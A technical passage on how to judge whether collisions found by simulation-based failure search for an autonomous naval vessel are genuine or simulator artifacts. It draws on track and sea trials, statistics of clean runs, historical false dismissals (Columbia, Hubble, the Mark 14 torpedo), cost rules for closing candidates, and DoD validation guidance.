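| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the real-world runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe in reality, including one collision. Of the other real-world runs, 93 per cent were safe. If all 23 runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The simulator clearly had some ability to predict danger.

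However, 62.5 per cent is probably too high an estimate for the navy's list. Fremont and colleagues drew their scenarios at random within set ranges, so no optimizer had steered them towards simulator errors. They also left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment made those harder to stage.

With fewer track runs, a team could have reached the wrong conclusion. One of the two unsafe cases failed in its first two runs and passed in the next two. A team that had made only two of those four runs, picked at random, would have had a one-in-six chance of seeing no failure.

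The two failures also had different causes. In the first, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car hit the dummy. In the second, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and overtaking. A live failure with the same label as the candidate may therefore come from a different weakness.

The failure check also caused some confusion because it measured distance from the centre of the car. The collision had a minimum distance of 2.06 metres, while another run reached 1.58 metres without a collision. The car is much longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian beside it could avoid contact while being closer to its centre than a pedestrian hit by the front bumper.

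### Uncrewed boats and the choice of live tests

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to help US military test ranges choose which few tests to run live. The tool searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario turns success into failure (Mullins, Stankiewicz et al., 2017, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*).

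The tool runs some scenarios in simulation and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried scenarios and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high, and updates the model. Finally, it groups the runs by outcome and picks out neighbouring runs with different outcomes. On artificial test problems with known boundaries between outcomes, it covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many runs as evenly spread sampling.

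Mullins and colleagues also applied the tool to a simulated undersea vehicle, which had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out, with three large obstacles in varying positions. They gave the vehicle simple software so that there would be boundaries to find. One of the researchers led the tool's installation at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, but the article gives no results from live tests.

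Scenarios on a boundary help locate the vessel's safe limits, but they are poor tests of whether a candidate is genuine. If a shift of a few metres changes the simulated outcome, a pass at sea may only mean that the other boat was a few metres out of position. A candidate surrounded by similar failures is a better test, because small staging errors shouldn't change the outcome.

*Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems* (Stankiewicz, 2022) applied a related search to boats. It generated 24,000 simulated encounters between an uncrewed boat and one or two others. The worst failures involved fast boats that ignored the rules while overtaking. In one, two boats came up from opposite sides at about 12 metres per second, and one passed within 35 metres of the uncrewed boat.

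Stankiewicz then ran 14 scenarios in the Chesapeake Bay with a 29-foot boat and a safety pilot on board. The other boats were simulated, with noise added to their positions to imitate imperfect sensors. Simulating them avoids the risk of a collision and allows many more runs per day. The real boat handled the scenarios that the dissertation describes. In one, it turned to starboard in a full circle to avoid a crossing boat that failed to give way.

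These trials are good evidence about the planning software and the boat's handling, but weaker evidence about the worst simulated failures, because none of the six scenarios described in detail repeats the double overtaking. They also don't test detection, and Stankiewicz writes that there is "no substitute for testing a complete end-to-end system".

A live trial also needs a failure check, which may differ from the simulator's. According to a press release from Johns Hopkins APL, experts used to stand on the bridge and grade uncrewed vessels' manoeuvres by hand. Some considered a 25-degree turn adequate and others wanted 30, so one captain could pass a 27-degree turn that another would fail. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* (Heistand and Payne, 2025) proposes a grading scheme modelled on teachers' rubrics. The navy can avoid much of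 the problem by correcting any errors in the simulator's check, recording every boat's position at sea, and applying the corrected check to the recording.

Public accounts of military trials rarely allow a comparison with simulation. Marine Technology News' *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) relays an announcement by the shipbuilder HII about two uncrewed boats for the US Marine Corps. Their sea tests included government-led assessments of the autonomy and trials in degraded environments. In it, HII calls the tests successful but doesn't report the number of runs or failures, or what simulation had predicted.

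### What a clean live trial proves

If the vessel collides once at sea in the same way as in the simulation, and in the conditions that the scenario represents, the candidate is genuine. Any number of clean runs can't prove the opposite. The limit that applies to clean repeats in simulation applies at sea too. After 30 independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

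$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095,$$

or 9.5 per cent. Over 300 such encounters, the trials would not rule out 28 collisions. The last column of the table assumes 25 runs a day, roughly what Fremont and colleagues managed on land. Trials at sea would probably take longer.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2 |
| 59 | 5% | 3 |
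| 299 | 1% | 12 |

Thirty clean runs on a calm afternoon would still provide almost no evidence about a collision that happened at night in three-metre waves.

### Wind, waves and timing

Testers can rarely reproduce a candidate's conditions exactly. Fremont and colleagues wanted the dummy to set off when the car reached a certain distance, but the equipment couldn't do that, so they started a timer when the car moved off and launched the dummy by hand when the timer ran out. The dummy moved at 1 metre per second, so a half-second error would put it half a metre out of place. That is more than the 0.27 metres by which one of the two unsafe cases had broken the 2.5-metre limit in simulation.

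Conditions are harder to control at sea than on a test track. The navy can choose a day with roughly the right wind and waves, but not the moment when a wave hides the fishing boat from the radar. Currents push both boats off their planned courses, and a human skipper won't turn at exactly the same second each time.

Suppose a collision occurs only when the fishing boat's starting distance ahead of the vessel is within 5 metres of a particular value, and the crew's errors in setting that distance have a standard deviation of 20 metres. Then only about one run in five tests the candidate. If 30 runs produce no collision, only about six of them tested the candidate, and a failure rate of up to 39 per cent remains plausible. If the skipper also has to turn at the right time, and does so in half of those six runs, only three test the candidate and the limit rises to 63 per cent.

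Testers can record the boats' positions, the wind and the waves, then rerun the simulation with those values to find out what they actually tested.

| Real vessel | Simulation with the recorded values | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Collides | Collides | The candidate is probably genuine, if the causes match |
| Passes | Passes | The trial missed the conditions that matter |
| Passes | Collides | The simulator is probably wrong, if both results repeat |
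| Collides | Passes | The simulator misses a real failure |

The vessel's pass in the second row gives no reason to think the original collision was a simulator artifact, because the simulator also predicts a pass in those conditions.

Fremont and colleagues repeated four of their track runs in simulation this way, five times each, and measured the worst mismatch between paths in position or timing. The simulated paths differed from the real one by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and from each other by about 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. A navy that found a difference like this could correct the model and check whether the candidate still fails.

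### When a live trial is impossible

Some candidates are too dangerous to stage, such as the vessel firing at a crewed fishing boat, and others involve equipment the navy doesn't have, such as an enemy's jammer. Testers can instead break the failure into the steps that led to it, test each step with as much real equipment as possible, and check that the output of each step really produces the next.

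In a hypothetical candidate failure, an enemy jammer disrupts the vessel's radar. The tracking software then mistakes a fishing boat for a hostile one, and the vessel fires at it.

| Step in the failure | Possible test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The jammer disrupts the radar | Feed an imitation jamming signal to the real radar in a shielded room | Whether the enemy's signal is similar |
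| The tracker confuses the two boats | Play the disrupted radar data to the real tracker | Jamming combined with real waves |
| The software orders the weapon to fire | Run the decision software on the tracker's output | Whether a human supervisor would intervene |
| The launcher obeys | Send the order to a launcher with an inert weapon | The weapon's flight and effect |

Engineers should test the connections between steps as carefully as the steps themselves, by recording the output of each test and using it as the input to the next, with the original timing. Suppose they instead test the decision software with an invented track that has a confidence of 90 per cent, and it fires. If the real tracker gives only 40 per cent confidence under jamming, the vessel might never fire.

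Good evidence for every step can still be weak evidence for the whole failure. If each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening in reality and they are independent, the chance of all four is 66 per cent. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. Clear evidence from real equipment that one step doesn't happen is more decisive, because it rules out that sequence of steps. Even then, the testers should check whether the vessel could reach the same result another way.

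This method only works if the system's parts can be separated. Lambertenghi and colleagues could give their modular system the true obstacle positions because it had a separate planner to receive them. Their neural network had nowhere to insert those positions between the camera and the steering, so they could only change its inputs and observe how the car drove.

Live trials can include a weapon's approach to its target without detonating the weapon. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) describes an exercise off California in October 2026, in which an uncrewed boat launched undersea vehicles that made simulated attacks on surface targets. Such runs can reveal failures in launch, navigation and approach in open water, but not in the warhead or in software that operates only when the weapon is armed.

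Failures in dense swarms are hard to reproduce because some depend on the number of boats. Four boats form 6 pairs that might collide or interfere with each other's radios, while 40 boats form 780. A trial with four real boats and 36 virtual ones can test how the real boats respond to data showing a crowd, but the virtual boats don't transmit anything. If the candidate failure depends on an overloaded radio channel, the navy could put 36 cheap transmitters on the range to supply the missing traffic. It would still have to report that it hadn't tested 40 moving hulls, with their wakes and the radar shadows they cast on each other.

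## How genuine failures get dismissed as artifacts

The testers will never test most of the vessel's 200 simulated collisions at sea. They have to close these on weaker evidence, and a few of those they close will be genuine failures. These mistakes are hard to notice because people rarely recheck a closed candidate until the real vessel has a collision.

### Reviewers who expect artifacts

In the replay example, a second simulator failed to reproduce 166 candidates, four of which were genuine failures. A reviewer who labels all 166 as artifacts without opening a file is right 97.6 per cent of the time. A careful reviewer who recognises the four genuine failures but mistakes ten artifacts for genuine ones is right 94 per cent of the time. If the navy judges reviewers by accuracy, or by how many candidates they close in a day, it will rate the careless reviewer higher.

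Expecting artifacts is reasonable when they are this common. If a reviewer finds evidence that is ten times as likely with a genuine failure as with an artifact, the odds that the candidate is genuine rise from 4:162 to 40:162, a probability of about 20 per cent. The candidate is still probably an artifact, but closing it as one is a mistake, because a one-in-five chance of a real collision deserves more work.

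Expectations formed on one search may also be wrong for the next. When Fremont and colleagues ran their simulated failures on a track, they saw danger in five of eight runs. Someone who had just worked with them would expect most failures to be genuine. Other people distrust simulators before they start. Afzal and colleagues surveyed 82 robotics developers, of whom 28 had decided against using simulation on some project, and 15 of those 28 gave poor realism as a reason. These developers would have a reason ready for dismissing a genuine failure, though the survey doesn't show that they would dismiss one.

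### One flaw that seems to explain everything

A reviewer who finds a simulator error in a recording may stop looking for other causes of the failure. But the error is evidence of an artifact only if it is more common in artifacts than in genuine failures. If the contact calculation goes wrong in 60 per cent of simulated collisions, whatever their cause, finding that error in one of them is no evidence either way. A controlled rerun with the error suppressed is better evidence. In the can task, 3 of the 21 failures with an ejection persisted when Zhou and colleagues suppressed the ejection.

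Testers can similarly misuse the validated envelope by dismissing a candidate collision that happens outside it, such as one at night in three-metre waves. The size of the simulator's error is unknown there, as is whether it makes the vessel look better or worse. Testers can easily go from knowing that the simulator hasn't been validated in those conditions to assuming that it is wrong in them, and then that the collision is false. The autonomy has also had the least live testing outside the envelope, so its undiscovered weaknesses may well be there.

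### Filters that hide whole regions

An automatic filter can dismiss far more candidates than a careless reviewer. Suppose the navy deletes every collision in waves above one metre, which removes 70 of the 200. The test report then lists no failures in rough seas, which a reader could mistake for good performance. If the filter also affects the score, the optimizer will stop searching those conditions.

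Filters based on agreement between simulators have a similar weakness. If only one of the navy's simulators models radar echoes from waves, the "invalid" rule in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* would discard every failure that those echoes cause. The filter could keep discarding these failures long after people had forgotten that the simulators differed.

A filter that labels candidates is safer than one that deletes them, because testers can then check a sample of those labelled as artifacts. But a small sample leaves a lot of room for error. If testers examine 30 of 70 such candidates and correctly find that all 30 are artifacts, the other 40 could still include as many as five genuine failures, at 95 per cent confidence.

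### Columbia's tiles and wing edge

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the strike while Columbia was in orbit.

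Boeing analysts used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had calibrated it with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was an estimated 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. The foam's speed, density and length-to-diameter ratio were within the formula's limits, but its diameter was three times the maximum.

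Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted this result partly because they knew that Crater did not model a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They also regarded Crater as "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than occurred in the calibration tests. But those tests had measured its bias only for small debris. The board describes Crater's precision as "unknown" for debris outside the validated limits.

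In findings published by Spaceflight Now, the board concluded that the foam critically damaged the wing's leading edge, which consisted of carbon panels, not tiles. It also judged Crater inadequate for assessing debris damage. Crater's prediction was therefore not simply a correct warning that people ignored.

The engineers had a more relevant warning about the panels from a similar formula, calibrated with ice, which indicated that debris would penetrate them if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Analysts had identified 15 possible strike regions and angles, and in one of these the foam would have hit the panels at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels and never fully explained its assumptions to the mission's managers.

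Photographs of the wing in orbit might have settled the question. NASA staff requested them three times, but managers decided not to ask the Defense Department for any. By then the managers expected foam strikes to be harmless. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights with usable images, and the earlier flights that lost it had all landed safely.

Columbia resembles failure search in that a model gave an alarming result outside its validated range, and engineers assumed it erred there in the same direction as it did inside the range. But the analysts were modelling a strike that had really happened, not one that an optimizer had picked from thousands for its high score, so they had less reason to discount the result than the navy has to discount its 200 collisions.

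### Hubble's mirror and the less trusted instruments

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 and produced blurred pictures. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board under Lew Allen, traced the blur to the main mirror, which was too flat towards its edge. The error was ten times the permitted limit.

The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, had checked the mirror's shape with a reflective null corrector, an instrument that uses two small mirrors and a lens to project an optical template of the correct surface. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, so the template was wrong. Technicians polished the mirror until it matched that template very accurately.

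Two other instruments showed the error before launch. The table gives errors in waves, where one wave is the wavelength of the test light. The mirror was wrong by about 0.4 waves.

| Instrument | Purpose | Reason for dismissing its result | Accuracy, as the board found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse null corrector | Imitate a perfect mirror, to align the main instrument | Staff blamed its own lens spacing | Better than 0.14 waves |
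| Refractive null corrector | Measure the finished mirror's central curvature | Staff thought it less precise than the main instrument | Better than 0.02 waves |

Perkin-Elmer believed only the main instrument could measure to 0.01 waves. The other two may not have been able to certify a mirror to that standard, but either could detect an error of 0.4 waves. A crude simulator can likewise reveal large errors in a detailed one. Suppose the crude simulator's positions are accurate to within 20 metres, and it shows a collision where the detailed simulator shows the boats passing 100 metres apart. The crude simulator's limited accuracy can't explain such a large difference, so the detailed simulator may be wrong.

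The parallel with the navy's problem is limited because Perkin-Elmer's staff were comparing measurements of a real mirror, without a simulator or a search. The parallel is closest when developers have tuned the autonomy in one simulator and then use a pass in that simulator to dismiss failures found in another. The autonomy may pass only because they tuned it there, just as the mirror matched the instrument that had guided its polishing. The board acknowledged that its judgments benefited from hindsight and that the surviving records were poor.

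### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 torpedo is a case from weapons testing, though the evidence is less independent than that for Columbia and Hubble. One main source, *Torpedoes*, is a chapter of the US Navy's own history of its Bureau of Ordnance. Another, *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), relies partly on a television documentary for the wartime tests.

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran about 10 feet deeper than its crews set it and often passed under its targets. The Navy's test station had missed the fault because its recorder calculated depth from water pressure and was positioned where the pressure didn't match the torpedo's true depth. The torpedo's own depth control had the same problem, so the two agreed. Testers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets to check the depth, and some of these results contradicted the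 recorder. The testers discounted those results because nets don't hang straight in a current.

Practice with the fleet didn't reveal the fault either. Crews always set practice shots to pass under the target ships, to avoid damaging the ships or the torpedoes, and nobody measured how far under they went. In 1938, half the torpedoes in one exercise off California malfunctioned, and many came up covered in mud from a seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau sent an officer, who found signs of poor maintenance or rough handling and gave them more weight than the mud.

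After the war began, submarine captains complained that their torpedoes ran too deep. According to Matthews, a Bureau team visited Pearl Harbor in January 1942 and blamed the crews. That June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired at nets off Australia and found that they ran an average of 11 feet too deep. The Bureau replied that he had not balanced them properly. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports that a second test, changed to meet the objection, gave the same result. The Bureau accepted the fault on 1 August. Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before Lockwood's tests, and the Navy had removed some captains from command for supposed incompetence or timidity, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*.

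Correcting the depth exposed two more faults. The magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship, sometimes went off too early, and the contact exploder often jammed in a direct hit. According to Matthews, 21 months of war passed before the Navy had fixed all three faults. Similarly, fixing a simulator error could expose a genuine failure that the error had hidden, so the vessel's testers should rerun the candidates they closed because of that error.

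The Bureau did have some reason for doubt. A fleet report from mid-1943 listed only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains reported hits with over 60 per cent of their torpedoes, while others in the same area and with the same equipment reported fewer than 10 per cent. *Torpedoes* gives these figures in the Bureau's defence but concedes that the official reports were wrong.

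The Bureau's mistake was the reverse of a false dismissal in failure search, because the torpedo passed its artificial tests and the reports of failure came from real use. The shared depth error still closely resembles the case of two simulators that agree because they contain the same mistake.

We know about all three cases because the dismissals turned out to be wrong. Engineers have presumably discounted many other alarms correctly, and no board investigates those. We can therefore use these cases to study how false dismissal happens, but not to estimate how often it happens.

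### Developers who judge their own system

In each case, the people assessing the evidence had something to lose if the problem was real. The Hubble programme was over budget, behind schedule and under threat of cancellation. Perkin-Elmer's quality staff reported to the manager of the project they were checking, and the company's engineering managers, with NASA's agreement, kept them out of key areas. The Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the torpedo and also judged the complaints about it.

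Linda Ham, who led Columbia's mission management team, was due to help manage the launch of the next shuttle flight. If flying with foam loss was unsafe, NASA's rules required delaying that flight, which could delay a high-priority part of the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that Ham's attention had already shifted from the danger Columbia faced to the consequences for the next mission.

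The vessel's developers would be in a similar position. They know the software best and can often recognise an artifact fastest. But a genuine failure may delay delivery by months, while an artifact only has to be logged. Replacing a biased reviewer may not help if the replacement faces the same deadline. In its chapter on organisational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that fixing only the technical fault and retraining or replacing individuals leaves the underlying problem in place. The navy should therefore decide, before the search begins, who will sign each verdict.

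### When to close a candidate

Testers can't investigate every candidate for ever. A simple rule is to close one only if

$$p\,q\,L < C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the failure is genuine, $q$ the chance that its conditions occur in service, $L$ the resulting loss and $C$ the cost of investigating. For one of the 166 rejected collisions, $p$ is 4/166, or about 2.4 per cent. Suppose $q$ is 10 per cent, a collision would cost 10 million dollars, and an investigation costs 5,000 dollars. Then

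$$\frac{4}{166} \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \approx 24{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

The expected loss is nearly five times the cost of investigating, so the navy should keep the candidate open, even though it is almost certainly an artifact. The answer depends heavily on $q$.

| Chance the conditions occur in service | Expected loss | Decision at a cost of 5,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120,000 dollars | Investigate |
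| 10% | 24,000 dollars | Investigate |
| 2% | 4,800 dollars | Close, narrowly |
| 1% | 2,400 dollars | Close |
| 0.1% | 240 dollars | Close |

The break-even point is about 2.1 per cent. Few testers could say confidently whether the true chance is 1 or 3 per cent, so many of their decisions near that point will be guesses.

The navy also has to decide whether $q$ refers to one vessel or the whole fleet. If each vessel has an independent 1 per cent chance of meeting the conditions, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 18 per cent. The expected loss from a single collision then rises from 2,400 to about 44,000 dollars, which changes the decision. An enemy can also raise $q$, because a combination of boats that would almost never occur in ordinary traffic becomes much more likely once a hostile crew learns that it defeats the vessel.

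The value of $p$ is an average for the group of 166. It should probably be lower for a candidate with a 20-metre position jump just before impact, and higher for one with normal physics throughout. But a tester who wants to close a candidate can get almost any answer by adjusting $p$ and $q$, so testers should write down both estimates before calculating the result.

The rule also assumes that an investigation would prevent the loss. If it has only a chance $r$ of finding a genuine failure and leading to a working fix, its expected benefit is $p\,q\,L\,r$. With the original figures, the navy should still investigate unless $r$ is below about 21 per cent. During Columbia's flight, Ham told a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage, which amounts to setting $r$ at zero. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described a rescue and repair scenario that might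 have saved the crew. The vessel's testers should also be wary of assuming that nothing can be done, because even if they can't repair the software, the navy can keep the vessel out of the conditions in which it fails.

The cost of investigating isn't fixed either. A complete test of Hubble's optics at the specified accuracy would have cost about as much as the optical assembly, but NASA's board concluded that a much less demanding test could have caught an error that large. The navy could likewise start with an exact replay and check the log for impossible accelerations. If that takes an hour, costs 100 dollars and has a good chance of revealing a genuine failure, it is worth doing for every row of the table.

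### Loss of life and escalation

The formula works best for losses that the navy can pay for, such as a damaged hull. If a candidate might kill people, $L$ has to include a price for their lives, and people disagree about what that price should be and whether to set one at all. The formula also multiplies chances by losses, so a one-in-ten chance of one death counts the same as a one-in-1,000 chance of 100 deaths. A navy might reasonably work much harder to prevent the second. Skipping the investigation also saves the navy money, but the people who die may be the crew of a fishing boat, who never agreed to the risk.

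Escalation is even harder to include. Suppose the vessel might ram a foreign warship and start a war that would cost a trillion dollars. If the collision had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting that war, $L$ would rise by 100 million dollars and the expected loss for the candidate would be about 265,000 dollars. If the chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be only about 26,500 dollars. Nobody has the data to tell those two chances apart, so the formula's answer looks precise but depends almost entirely on a guess.

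For candidates like these, a fixed rule is probably better than a calculation. The navy could require an investigation of any physically possible failure that might kill someone or lead the vessel to attack the wrong target, and use the formula for the rest. It would have to define "physically possible" carefully, or reviewers under pressure could use that phrase to dismiss the same candidates.

### The case against investigating everything

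Investigating all 166 rejected candidates would cost 830,000 dollars. If each of the four genuine failures among them could cause a separate collision, their expected loss is 4 million dollars, so on paper the work pays for itself. But a navy may have the money and too few engineers. If the 5,000 dollars for each candidate pays for four days of an engineer's time, the work would take one engineer 664 days, or about three working years.

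Those engineers could be more useful investigating the 34 collisions that the second simulator did reproduce. Each has a 47 per cent chance of being a genuine failure, so its expected loss is about 470,000 dollars, nearly 20 times that of a rejected candidate. With limited staff, the navy should begin with the candidates that offer the greatest expected benefit per day of work. It may never reach some candidates that pass the cost rule, and those should stay open.

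Too many artifacts can also make developers stop trusting the search. They would examine, on average, more than 40 of the rejected candidates for each genuine failure, and after a few months they may stop reading the reports carefully. Trying to avoid every false dismissal could then cause more of them. Sorokin and colleagues consider a missed failure worse than a false one, but their comparison concerns a single scenario, not the effect of hundreds of false alarms on developers.

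The most serious objection is that engineers may change the real system to prevent a failure that exists only in the simulator. Suppose a solver error repeatedly puts fishing boats in the vessel's path, and the developers respond by making the vessel stop for anything within 300 metres. The simulated collisions disappear, but in a busy channel the real vessel now stops in front of other ships. Work on the Hubble mirror involved both this mistake and false dismissal. While Perkin-Elmer's staff were dismissing two correct warnings, its technicians were polishing the mirror to remove errors that appeared only when it was measured against the faulty instrument's template, and every correction moved the mirror further from the right shape.

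That danger is a reason to be careful about fixes, but it doesn't justify closing candidates early. The developers can investigate a suspicious collision without changing the autonomy. Before they change it, they should show that the failure still occurs without the suspected simulator error, and after the change they should check that the vessel still handles ordinary traffic.

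## Recording verdicts and repairing the simulator in defence testing

Each of the vessel's 200 collisions needs a written verdict, which the navy uses to decide whether to repair the autonomy, repair the simulator or keep investigating. The procedure below combines the methods and evidence from earlier sections and is not an official standard.

### From 200 collisions to a few causes

The testers first group the collisions by how they happened, using details such as which boat the vessel hit, the task its software was carrying out, and the first implausible event in the log. Suppose this gives 15 groups, the largest with 40 collisions.

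Testers who investigate only three of those 40 and give the rest the same verdict can miss genuine failures. If two of the 40 are genuine and the others are artifacts, three picked at random will miss both 85 per cent of the time. The testers should use the three to find a likely cause, then rerun all 40 with that error suppressed. Any collision that still happens needs its own investigation. A computer can do the reruns overnight, so checking all 40 takes the testers little more work than checking three.

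Next, the testers order the candidates by the harm they would do if genuine, and rank those of similar severity by expected benefit per day of work.

For each candidate, they then run the checks in increasing order of $c/h$ until one settles the verdict, where $c$ is the effort a check takes and $h$ is its chance of settling the verdict. This order minimizes the expected total effort if the chances are independent.

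| Check | Cost in dollars | Chance of settling the verdict | $c/h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the log | 100 | 40% | 250 |
| Controlled rerun | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Test with the vessel's own computer and radar recordings | 14,000 | 40% | 35,000 |

In this order, the average cost per candidate is

$$100 + 0.6 \times 1{,}000 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 14{,}000 = 4{,}900 \text{ dollars}.$$

In the reverse order it is 14,630 dollars. A replay in a second simulator isn't in the table because it rarely settles a verdict, though it can help the testers decide what to investigate next.

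### Five verdicts and their evidence

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | The real vessel fails for the same reason in the scenario's conditions. If nobody can stage the scenario, the failure persists without the known simulator errors, and tests with real equipment support each step | Repair the autonomy or restrict its use |
| Artifact with identified cause | A named error, reruns in which removing only that error stops the failure, and clean runs that the removal leaves unchanged | Repair the simulator, failure check or test software |
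| Impossible scenario | A stated physical or operational limit that the scenario breaks, and the result of the nearest possible version | Repair the scenario generator |
| Mixed | Removing a simulator error makes the failure rarer or milder, and the remaining failure meets the standard for genuine | Repair both |
| Unresolved | A list of the checks already made and of the evidence that would settle the matter | Keep the case open and set a review date |

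To record a failure as an artifact, testers must name the simulator error that caused it, because genuine failures can also be flaky or occur in runs that contain simulator errors. If the failure is a flaky collision, they need enough reruns to show that removing the error stopped it.

A scenario counts as impossible only if it breaks a limit that the navy set before the search. For example, if a simulated fishing boat turns on the spot at 25 knots, the testers replace the turn with the tightest one a real boat of that size could make and run the scenario again. If the vessel still hits the boat, the new run becomes a separate candidate.

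In a mixed case, a collision might happen in 18 of 20 repeats while the solver misplaces a boat by 5 metres, and in 6 of 20 once the testers remove that error. Testers who called it an artifact would discard a failure that still occurs in 30 per cent of runs, and if they called it genuine without mentioning the error, they would report three times the correct rate.

Suppose the navy ends up with 11 genuine failures, five mixed cases, 140 artifacts with an identified cause, 14 impossible scenarios and 30 unresolved candidates. If the settled verdicts are correct, the number of genuine failures, counting the mixed cases, is between 16 and 46. Reporting only the 16 would in effect treat all 30 unresolved candidates as artifacts.

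### What to do after an artifact verdict

Repairing the simulator can turn old passes into failures as well as the reverse. In the earlier example, the drag table stopped at 20 knots, and too little drag made the simulated vessel slow down too gradually and hit things. The same error would let it speed up too quickly, so in other runs it may have escaped from a boat that would have hit the real vessel. A team that reran only the collisions after correcting the table would miss those false passes.

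The weekend search took about 2,000 runs to find its 200 collisions, leaving about 1,800 passes to recheck. Rerunning them all takes less computing than the original search. If the simulator is too slow for that, the testers can start with near misses and runs that relied on the faulty part of the table.

After fixing the drag error, the testers should also rerun the collisions they attributed to it and reopen any that still happen. Then they need to run a new search, because the old one used some of its runs on scenarios that only looked dangerous because of the error. They can keep the old artifacts as permanent tests of the simulator, in case a later software update brings the error back.

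### How a mask can hide a genuine failure

To mask a region, the testers set the search to skip the conditions in which the simulator goes wrong. This takes an hour, while a repair may take weeks.

Suppose the hull contact calculation is unreliable when boats approach each other at more than 30 knots. Sixty of the 200 collisions happen above that speed. Of these, 56 are artifacts and four are genuine.

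| Action | Candidates left | Genuine failures left | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Mask | 140 | 16 | 11% |
| Repair | 144 | 20 | 14% |

The mask removes 60 candidates but barely raises the share that are genuine failures, and it hides four of the genuine failures, a fifth of the total. Those four may matter more than most, since a hostile boat would probably attack at high speed.

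Penalizing the unreliable region can hide genuine failures just as masking it does. Suppose the search looks for the smallest gap between boats, and the testers add 50 metres to every gap in that region. A genuine collision there now scores the same as a harmless 50-metre pass elsewhere, so the optimizer searches elsewhere. A smaller penalty doesn't separate genuine collisions from artifacts either, because both have a gap of zero and receive the same penalty.

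Penalizing the error itself works better. The testers could run a detector for impossible position jumps and lower the scores of only the runs that contain one. Genuine high-speed collisions without a jump would keep their scores. But the optimizer may then produce runs with jumps just below the detector's threshold, such as many jumps of 1.9 metres if the detector flags those over 2 metres. The testers should also inspect a sample of the flagged runs.

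A mask is reasonable while someone repairs the simulator. It needs an expiry date, and the test report should list the masked conditions as untested.

### US rules on simulation errors

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) requires programme managers to track all of a simulation's limitations and deficiencies. The department's broader instruction on operational testing, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), calls for two trackers, one for the system's deficiencies and vulnerabilities and one for the simulation's problems. Programme managers must also hold regular deficiency review boards.

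Genuine failures would go into the first tracker, artifacts into the second and mixed cases into both. An unresolved candidate has no obvious place, so it could easily be lost. The simplest solution is to enter it in both, marked as undecided.

Manual 5000.102 also bars testers from validating a simulation with data that they used to create, fit or train it. Suppose the navy corrects the drag table using all 40 of its recordings of emergency stops at sea. A close match with those stops would then be poor evidence that the new table is right. The navy could instead use 25 recordings for the repair and keep 15 to check the result.

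When there are no live data to compare, as with the vessel at night in three-metre waves, the Department of Defense's simulation manual suggests examining how the results vary across the range of conditions, testing their sensitivity to uncertain values, comparing them with a high-fidelity model or asking experts to review them. It also describes validating each part of a model separately, as well as the connections between parts.

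Sensitivity tests are probably the most useful of these for a single candidate. The testers could vary the strength of the radar echoes across the plausible range for waves. If the vessel collides at every strength, its failure doesn't depend on the exact value. If it collides only when the echoes are very strong, the navy can measure whether waves at sea produce echoes that strong.

According to the manual, missing live data may prevent accreditation, which is the formal approval of a simulation for a particular use. Accreditation covers only the conditions for which testers have completed validation.

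Repairs may depend on a contractor, and the manual tells test organisations to seek contract terms that give the government access to important simulation tools and the contractor's help in improving them. It also requires them to protect reports of weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A full recording of a collision might reveal such a weakness, so the navy could send the contractor a shortened scenario that shows only the physics error.

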